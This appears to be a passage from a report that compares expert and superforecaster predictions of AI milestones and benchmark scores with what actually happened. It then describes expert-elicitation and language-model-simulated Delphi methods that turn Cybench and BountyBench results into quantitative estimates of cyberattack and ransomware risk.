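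The wording of a milestone involves the same tradeoff. McCaslin and colleagues note that joining two conditions with AND narrows the target, which helps when each is a weak sign by itself. Joining them with OR broadens it, which helps when each is a strong sign but would miss many cases by itself. Eight of the ten questions they list that combine different themes related to AI alignment use AND, so their interviewees may have leaned towards avoiding false alarms, the opposite of what Cremer and Whittlestone recommend.

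A regulator can also watch several indicators together instead of waiting for one event. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to use clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is emerging. Seven of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study took a similar approach, estimating the probability of extinction for all 16 combinations of four indicators. Their combined estimate would rise to 10.7 times its original level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

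With such a cluster, the regulator can match its response to the strength of the evidence. One indicator might justify a few weeks of an analyst's time, while three might justify hiring inspectors. AI companies that tie stricter safeguards to test results face a similar choice. It is best to decide on these responses before any indicator appears, because people who would have to pay for a response may later find reasons to dismiss the warning.

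## Did AI milestones arrive when, and in the order, experts expected?

A regulator who picks milestones from a map relies on experts for their rough dates and order. Some of these forecasts can now be checked. In recent years, progress in language and mathematics has mostly come earlier than experts expected, while several milestones in robotics and games were not reached by the forecast dates. The experts' record on order is even weaker, and order matters more than dates for a causal graph.

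### The same questions in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggests the answers could be useful because, although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular. The respondents expected many of the milestones within ten years, so others could later check how reliable their forecasts were.

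Levermore (2023) checked the experts' forecasts six and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones and estimated that the experts had expected about nine by then. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. So the experts had the overall pace about right in 2016.

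Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 forecasts with those from 2022, when Grace repeated the survey with the same wording and mostly new respondents. The table shows some of the milestones, with the median year in which each group expected an even chance of success. The last column gives each milestone's status in 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
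| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | no |
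| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | no |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | no |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | no |

Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 group expected and six that came later, though the dates in his full table suggest that seven or eight were late. Five of the late milestones were still unmet: telephone banking, Angry Birds, laundry, beating the best StarCraft players, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

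The 2022 group did much worse. Alexander counts nine milestones as reached in this comparison, all before the forecast date. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. A few had happened before the survey, including poker, which a program had mastered in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that questions about these finished tasks meant something harder. But that can't explain five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

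Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible. If everyone had done this, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas if respondents had held firm views about dates and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved. The median shift was three years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group did well partly because progress happened to match the timescales that sounded reasonable, so one good round of forecasts is limited evidence that the next will be good.

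The date for HLMI, in Grace and colleagues' strict sense, shows a similar pattern. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports 2060 for the researchers newly contacted in 2019, and the 2022 survey also gave 2060. After ChatGPT's release, the date fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. It hardly moved for six years, then fell by 18 years in about two and a half. Nobody can yet say which date was most accurate, but an official who planned around the 2022 survey would have had to revise the plan a year later.

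Most of these surveys had different respondents each time, so a change in the average answer can come from a change in who answered. The 2019 team avoided this for part of its sample by resurveying people who had answered in 2016, and got 49 matched pairs of answers. In 2022, only 45 of about 740 respondents had taken part before.

Some forecasts can't be scored even though their dates have passed. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and two colleagues asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five years ended in 2023, but nobody keeps a full list of paid tasks that records which ones AI could do.

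### Forecasting test scores

Benchmark scores are easier to check. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four tests would be in June of every year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 68%. The forecasters had given scores this high a very low probability on both tests.

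Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a test of recognising actions in videos. It was somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test that uses images altered to fool the system. Forecasters had expected a score of 70.4% on it.

A team published the 50.3% score on MATH on the day the forecasting question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed one day earlier, the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. Scoring a forecast on a single date therefore measures luck as well as skill. The forecasters were still wrong about the following years, because they didn't expect the score to pass 50% until 2025. A second forecasting team, which Steinhardt hired for its good record and interest in AI, gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

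Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median. Metaculus's crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. He had warned them that their median of 72.5% was too low, since combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

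He had also published his reasons, so they can be checked, which date surveys rarely allow. He had correctly named most of the causes of the 18-point rise in the MATH score, such as larger models and better use of step-by-step solutions. However, he forgot that developers train larger models on more data, and he didn't consider that the next record-holder might have less specialised mathematical training than the last one. These errors partly cancelled out. A forecast can therefore be almost exactly right even if its list of causes is faulty, so an accurate date is weak evidence for the causal arrows behind it.

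### AI experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament directly compared superforecasters with domain experts. From June to October 2022, 169 participants from the two groups made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. A companion article from the institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, reports the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

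| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer on all four outcomes. On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. All four outcomes depended largely on progress in language models, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

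Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, perhaps because the experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about how AI develops.

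Steinhardt also ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, with Metaculus and himself first and Hypermind last. He was judging his own work, and since the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, he had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. But he did find a clear mistake by the superforecasters, who were 95% sure in the tournament's first stage that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Most seem not to have known that a new model had just reached 50%.

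These results weaken the case for giving questions about dates mainly to trained forecasters. On AI, it seems safer to have both groups answer and to show the forecasters the latest results. Combining answers also helps, since the median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did worse than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such formulas.

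AI also seems harder to forecast than most subjects forecasters are asked about. Alexander reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The crowd beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all the questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so organisers could learn little from short-term results about whose long-term views to trust.

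### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later group did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the organisation AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the actual outcomes.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
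| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters predicted the scores on two tests almost exactly, overestimated one and underestimated two. Some had expected companies to hide good hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, which is a reason to ask separately what AI will be able to do and what its developers will report. Most of the forecasters who worked in AI were fairly new to it, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so the group doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner. As Epoch AI points out, two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about how much they matter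 for HLMI.

The same forecasters did worse on events outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which they had given only a 30% chance. The target events on a canary map are usually of this kind, so forecasters who predict benchmark scores well may predict them less well.

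*Hurtling through 2026*, a review on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, scores one person's January predictions for 2026 with five months of the year left. By early March, the forecast for the length of software task that AI completes half the time already looked too low. The forecaster also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster decided that this prediction had failed too, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous. Even an ambiguous case in 2026 makes the first survey's date of 2066 look decades too late.

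The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also forecast task length for the end of 2026, but nobody can score them until January.

### Did the milestones come in the expected order?

Order and timing are separate tests of a panel's forecasts, because a panel can get every date wrong and still get the order right. If all its dates were five years too late, a causal graph based on the same beliefs could still be useful.

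Experts disagreed from the start about when, and in what order, AI milestones would arrive. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed people at a conference on artificial general intelligence about four milestones: passing third grade, passing the Turing test, doing work worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing humans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that only 21 people took part, and 18 of them also answered follow-up questions. Cremer and Whittlestone cite this survey when they warn that experts find many different relationships between milestones plausible. The participants had all chosen to attend the same specialised conference, so a panel from several disciplines would probably disagree even more.

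The 2016 survey is a better test, because it had 32 milestones and many have resolved. Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, which worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled only once. The figures in his table give an average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles, so the experts' real advantage was roughly half as large as his single shuffle indicated.

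By Levermore's count, the experts gave eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of happening by early 2023. Four of those eight happened, as did six of the other 24. Chance alone would produce a difference in rates at least this large nearly one time in five. Someone who knew only that ten milestones would arrive, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore's method puts the experts at some disadvantage by rounding their probabilities down, but the evidence that they knew the order is still weak.

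As of 2022, there was almost no correlation between the order in which experts expected AI milestones and the order in which they arrived. Alexander puts it at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. AI still hadn't reached the milestone that the experts expected first, Angry Birds.

The errors followed a pattern, however. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Mathematics later moved faster than expected too. In 2016, experts expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, about 30 years after they expected it to fold laundry. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a different contest, for school pupils, but it is hard enough to show that AI did not need to learn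 to fold laundry before it could do difficult mathematics.

The order in which milestones arrive also depends on what companies try to build. A well-funded laboratory has more to gain from a system that writes software than from one that wins at Angry Birds. The surveys asked what was feasible, but people checking the forecasts can usually see only what somebody has done.

### What became of the HLMI milestones?

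Cremer and Whittlestone's 34 milestones come from interviews in 2019 and early 2020. They have no set thresholds, so deciding whether one has been reached is partly a matter of judgement. The table gives this report's own sorting of ten of them as of October 2026, and some of the evidence is several years old.

| Milestone | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | reached | AI wrote acceptable school history essays by 2023, on Alexander's count |
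| Reading comprehension | reached | language models beat most forecasts on QuALITY |
| Mathematical reasoning | reached | Olympiad gold standard in 2025; new theorems in 2026 |
| Analogical reasoning | disputed | chatbots can explain analogies, but may be repeating similar ones from their training text |
| Flexible memory | disputed | systems can look up stored notes; it is less clear that they revise what they have learned |
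| Efficient learning | disputed | models can learn a task from a few examples, but only after training on enormous amounts of text |
| Navigating brittle environments | disputed | 72.6% on OSWorld, but its tasks are short and have clear goals |
| Conscious perception | disputed | no agreed test |
| Continual learning | not reached | developers normally fix a model's internal settings before releasing it |
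| Scalability (learning more without disproportionately more data and computing power) | not reached | scaling up was the main source of the MMLU gains that Steinhardt examined in 2023 |

The last two verdicts are the least certain, because outsiders can see a success more easily than they can rule one out. A company may have an unannounced model that learns continually. For scalability, people could also disagree about how much extra data is disproportionate.

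The optimists among Cremer's interviewees were right to expect deep learning to overcome the grammar problem. The disputed group is large mainly because the definitions are loose, and better models alone won't settle those disputes.

### Testing the arrows from flexible memory

The map has an arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning. One way to test it is to ask a chatbot how a bank run resembles a panic in a theatre, using a new conversation with any feature that saves notes between conversations switched off. A good answer seems to show analogical reasoning without flexible memory. If so, flexible memory is not necessary for analogical reasoning, and the arrow is wrong if it means "is necessary for".

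A single system can't refute the weaker reading of the arrow, that progress on memory makes progress on analogy more likely. Even though the chatbot succeeded, systems with better memories might find more analogies, or more distant ones. Cremer and Whittlestone state that their arrows have only this weaker meaning, so strictly speaking the chatbot's success doesn't contradict their map. But a claim this hard to refute also gives a regulator little guidance.

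A defender of the stronger arrow could reply that the chatbot does have the memory it needs. Cremer and Whittlestone's table defines flexible memory as the ability to "store, recognise and retrieve knowledge" for use in new tasks. Training has stored facts about banks and theatres in the network, and the chatbot retrieves them. Elsewhere, the paper's definition also includes updating what is stored when new knowledge arrives, which a chatbot with fixed settings can do only within a conversation. Memory came before analogy, as the arrow implies, under the first definition but not the second. For the arrow to be testable, the experts would have had to choose one definition in advance.

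The arrow from flexible memory to continual learning fits events better, since neither ability has clearly arrived. This is consistent with flexible memory being necessary for continual learning, but also with the two being unrelated and both hard. Seeing one arrive before the other would be more informative. Continual learning without flexible memory would be strong evidence that memory isn't necessary, though the definitions are so close that people might conclude the system had both.

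The other canary of 2020, symbol-like representations, raises a different problem, because people could detect it only through the advances it was meant to precede. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that it underpins grammar and mathematical reasoning, both of which have now arrived. It may well have come first, since a network that solves Olympiad problems might contain something like symbols, but a regulator waiting for it would have had nothing to see. Steinhardt attributed progress on MATH to stronger models, more training data and solutions written out in steps, none of which shows that a network has begun to represent the world in symbols. Outsiders would mostly have inferred that from the mathematics scores themselves, which would have given them no lead time.

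### Scale or prerequisites?

The simplest explanation for much of this record is that companies trained larger models on more data, which improved many abilities together. The clearest case is the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, which included sorting long lists, answering factual questions and explaining moves in a game. The experts' predicted dates for these spanned about six years, but one system reached all five at once. If each milestone had depended on the one before, we would expect at least some gap between them.

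Test scores also tend to rise together. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate well with scores on three tests that involve more programming, and suggests that all five may partly measure one underlying capability. The tasks look very different, since FrontierMath consists of advanced mathematics problems and OSWorld includes tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Neither skill seems likely to be a prerequisite for the other, so a shared cause is the more natural explanation.

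Scale can't be the whole explanation, because robotics and resistance to altered images fell behind. Companies' models also differ in lasting ways. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have mostly been better at software engineering than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics, although by spring 2026 the mathematics gap had narrowed to within one point on Epoch AI's index. If scale were all that mattered, two models at the same general level should have the same strengths. One likely reason they don't is that companies choose what to train for. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, and that Anthropic often puts this test first in its announcements.

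As in the earlier example of two milestones with a shared cause, correlations between abilities can't show which way an arrow should point.

More detailed data can also make one capability seem necessary for another when it isn't. Suppose testers examine 100 AI systems and find that 40 have neither memory nor analogical reasoning, 30 have only memory, and 30 have both. Memory seems necessary for analogical reasoning, since no system has the second without the first. But the testers could get the same counts if neither capability helped the other, and memory appeared in any model above a certain size and analogical reasoning in any model above ten times that size. Every model large enough for analogical reasoning would then also have memory.

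Testers could tell the two explanations apart by removing a large model's memory, or by comparing models of the same size whose developers gave them different memory. Until someone does this, a regulator can still treat memory as a sign that analogy is coming, provided that companies keep building larger models. If they switched to small models with excellent memory, the sign would be reliable only if memory itself helps produce analogy.

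## How are expert judgements used to turn AI test results into risk estimates?

Some recent risk models use milestones that are much easier to check than flexible memory. Each milestone is a test problem that an AI system can solve, and the target event is a harm, such as the money companies lose to cyberattacks in a year. Experts estimate how solving the problem changes the harm, because no experiment measures this directly. On a causal graph, their estimates would be the numbers on the arrows from a test result to the steps of an attack.

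### Five hacking problems and one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot of this approach. In its scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company for money. The scenario has six parts: the number of such groups, how often each one attacks, the chance of getting in, the chance of then producing working malicious software, the chance of then achieving the attack's aims, and the damage. The pilot covered only the malicious software step. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success at 25% for that step without AI.

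Cybersecurity experts reviewed five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. They used a quick form of the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes per task.

The organisers invited 20 people, and 11 accepted. Two couldn't attend, two left after an hour, and the organisers discarded the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. That left complete answers from only five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other. One participant was also an author of the paper. The table shows the averages of the final estimates, and its first two rows include estimates from the people who left early.

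| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

At the time, leading models could reliably solve tasks that took people up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues concluded that such models raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The best Cybench score more than doubled during 2025, so models were soon solving some of the harder tasks.

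For the hardest task, the final answers in Group A were 70%, 70% and 75%, while both people in Group B answered 38%. The average of 58% therefore doesn't reflect the view of anyone on the panel. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a system that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas a real attacker faces many messy, connected problems. They also thought that few people know how to use AI well for this.

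The discussions may have widened the gap. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion gave them a reason to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. If the organisers had divided the experts differently, both averages might have changed. With two or three people in each group, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the individuals and how much from their conversations.

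The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. A random order might reduce this effect. The experts made different assumptions about how well the company defended itself and how much time the criminals had, and a more detailed scenario would fix that problem.

### From one step to a year of attacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend this exercise to whole attacks. Like most of the pilot's authors, they work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. In its simplest form, their estimate of a year's expected harm is

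$$H = N \times A \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, each $p$ is the chance of completing one step given that the earlier ones succeeded, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. AI could raise any of these.

The modellers first choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities. The modellers keep a few that are plausible, resemble past attacks, or are likely to change because of AI. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but think that is acceptable for a 12-month forecast.

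The modellers then break each attack into steps. Smaller steps are easier to match with a test and show more clearly where AI helps. But an expert who knows from experience how often attackers get into a certain kind of network may have much less idea how likely each route is, and a list of routes will miss some. The modellers therefore stop dividing a step when there are good data for the whole step. As with the HLMI map, the researchers draw the structure themselves, but here they have outside experts review it.

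Next, they estimate each number without AI, using incident records and past cases. To test the review process, they altered 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model and wrote false reasons to match. They warned the reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, that some values might be false. He questioned all three, though sometimes mildly. For example, he called an estimate they had raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. This is encouraging, but the paper includes his comments on only the three altered steps, so it's unclear whether he objected to the genuine estimates just as often.

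For each step that AI might affect, the modellers then pick a benchmark. It should involve relevant skills, and the best systems should still score well below the maximum. The modellers also need to rank its tasks by difficulty, and they assume that a system that can solve one task can solve all the easier ones. This assumption can fail. In the pilot, some experts thought the two-hour task was tedious rather than advanced, which may be why their average estimate was no higher than for the previous task.

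Finally, for each step and quantity that AI could change a lot, experts answer the pilot's question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They give a best guess and a range.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes an approach closer to Cremer and Whittlestone's. Its risk model centres on one bottleneck, the ability to develop exceptionally powerful exploits for widely used software, rather than on a ladder of test problems. A regulator can watch for a single bottleneck more easily than for small changes in a dozen estimates, but only if there is a good test for it.

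### One estimate, from test score to damages

Suppose a company tests a new AI system on Cybench, and the hardest task it can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten, under the methodology) took the fastest human team three hours. Three hours falls between two of the pilot's tasks, for which the average estimates of the criminals' chance of producing working software were 35% and 48%. A straight line between those estimates gives about 41% for the new system.

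To see how this affects total damage, suppose that ten attacker groups each attack 20 times a year, that 10% of attempts get in, that 40% of those with working software achieve their aims, and that each success causes 5 million dollars in damage. Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks a year is 10 × 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2, and the expected damage is 10 million dollars. Raising the 25% to 41% increases the damage to about 16 million. Group A's estimates would give about 19 million and Group B's about 13 million, so the damage AI adds is about 9 million by Group A's estimates and 3 million by Group B's, a threefold difference.

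The full method also carries each expert's uncertainty through the calculation. For a probability, the analyst fits a Beta distribution to the expert's range. This is a curve between 0 and 1 that can lean to either side. For an amount such as damage, the analyst uses a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. If an attack will most likely cost 5 million dollars but could cost anything from 1 to 21 million, the mean is 7 million. Using only best guesses would therefore understate the expected damage.

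A computer then draws a value for every number in the model, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. In each run, all the values come from the same expert, because mixing experts would make the worst results look rarer than they should. For example, suppose one expert gives 60% to each of two steps and another gives 30% to each. The chance of completing both steps is 36% according to the first expert and 9% according to the second. If the computer picked an expert at random for each step, it would combine the two 60% estimates in only a quarter of the runs instead of half.

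Three simplifications make the totals too low. The calculation leaves out any route the modellers haven't listed. It also doesn't account for more attackers being drawn in when attacks are more likely to succeed. And the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks, so rare, enormous losses have too little influence on the totals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge all three and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

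### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its indicators are Cybench and BountyBench; the latter tests AI systems on flaws in real software. The paper estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the harm.

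According to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), AI increased the estimated risk across the different attacks, but for different reasons. Sometimes it mainly gave attackers new abilities, and in other cases it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. These differences matter for defence. A company that gets better at catching sophisticated software, for example, may still have trouble with ten times as many ordinary attacks.

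*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports some of the estimates that a panel of nine human experts gave for a ransomware risk model. With help from the most capable AI system they considered, the median estimate of the number of criminal groups rose from 10 to 30, and the number of attempts per group rose from 200 to 400 a year. Multiplying the medians gives a sixfold increase in attempts, from 2,000 to 12,000 a year. The experts expected a much smaller increase in the average ransom paid, from $550,000 to $750,000 in their first-round estimates, so their answers suggest that defenders should worry more about additional attacks than about larger ransoms.

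Murray and colleagues expect one such effect to be visible outside the model. They predict that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each group will carry out so many more attacks of one type that firms that track cybercrime should notice, so this prediction, at least, can be checked.

### Can language models stand in for the panel?

Completing one of these risk models can take the experts up to a month of part-time work. The SaferAI team therefore also tried having a language model answer the questions as five invented experts, such as a specialist who stages attacks to test a company's defences.

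Lorenz and Fritz tested this idea in more detail by running Delphi studies in which language models were both the experts and the facilitator. Repeating the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated panel on questions with known answers. They took published scores of AI agents (language models equipped with tools) on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the other scores and short descriptions of the agents. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Always guessing the average of the remaining scores would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. Two models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were about as accurate as those two. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, was clearly worse on Cybench, with an average error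 of 10.8 points.

For these two leading models, the correlations between estimates and true scores were 0.91 to 0.98, but the BountyBench figure overstates the estimators' skill. Agents on that benchmark scored at most 12.5% at detecting flaws and 25% to 90% at repairing them, so an estimator could do fairly well just by knowing the type of task. Within each type, the average correlation was 0.71.

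The simulated experts didn't seem to be repeating scores from their training text. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without giving any other information, the errors were about three to four times as large. The estimates also depended on relevant evidence. The correlation was negative on two of the three benchmarks when the simulated panel didn't have the names of the agents and benchmarks, and it rose above 0.9 when the panel had both.

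The stated ranges were less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as proper confidence intervals.

Five simulated experts are also much less varied than five people. In the first round of the ransomware study, different roles on the same model gave estimates 2.4 points apart on average, while the same role on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the simulated experts saw a summary of the panel's answers, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A panel run on a single model would therefore agree almost perfectly, but on a number that depends on the model. In a separate test on the malware question, replacing the specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the average by only two or three points. Organisers who want a range of views should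 use several models, since adding more roles is unlikely to add much.

### Agreeing with people and being right

The simulated experts estimated the scores of AI agents well, but their estimates of criminals' success rates are harder to check. Nobody knows the true rates, so Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the simulated experts' estimates with those of human experts.

On the pilot's question about malicious software, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, while Group B's differed from Group A's by 16.6. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from Group A's by 12.8. But Group A had only three or four members, and if Group B is right about competition tasks, GPT-5.1 shares Group A's mistake. SaferAI's simulated experts, by contrast, gave lower estimates than human experts of how useful a system that had mastered Cybench would be, because Cybench contains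 only competition tasks.

For the ransomware model, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for quantities. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI system.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
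| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The choice of language model therefore changes the expected number of attacks by a factor of almost 19. Both models' explanations included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, so the explanations don't show which number to prefer. The human figure may also be wrong.

A badly worded question caused a different kind of error. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about that average, but it could also be read as asking for the average over all successful attacks, which is $165,000 because most victims pay nothing. Four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000. An analyst who then applied the 30% payment rate again would have counted the non-payers twice and ended up with about $50,000.

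One expert simulated by Opus 4.1 used the intended figure and estimated $575,000, then lowered this to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and explained that the others might be mixing two quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's median estimates came within 6% of the human medians at every level of AI capability.

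Lorenz and Fritz present this as an advantage of simulated panels, since they could find the cause and repeat the study cheaply. But the human answers made the error easy to notice. Someone who used only simulated experts might have missed it, particularly with Opus 4.1, which mentioned the calculation in its intermediate reasoning but not in its written reasons. Organisers could guard against this by having a few people answer a sample of the questions before relying on a language model for the rest.

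Agreement was also weaker outside cybersecurity. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres for both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. This is a quick way to update an estimate, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is right.

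### Objections from the workshop and the modellers' replies

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Papadatos are among its authors, so some of its criticism comes from the people who built the cyber models.

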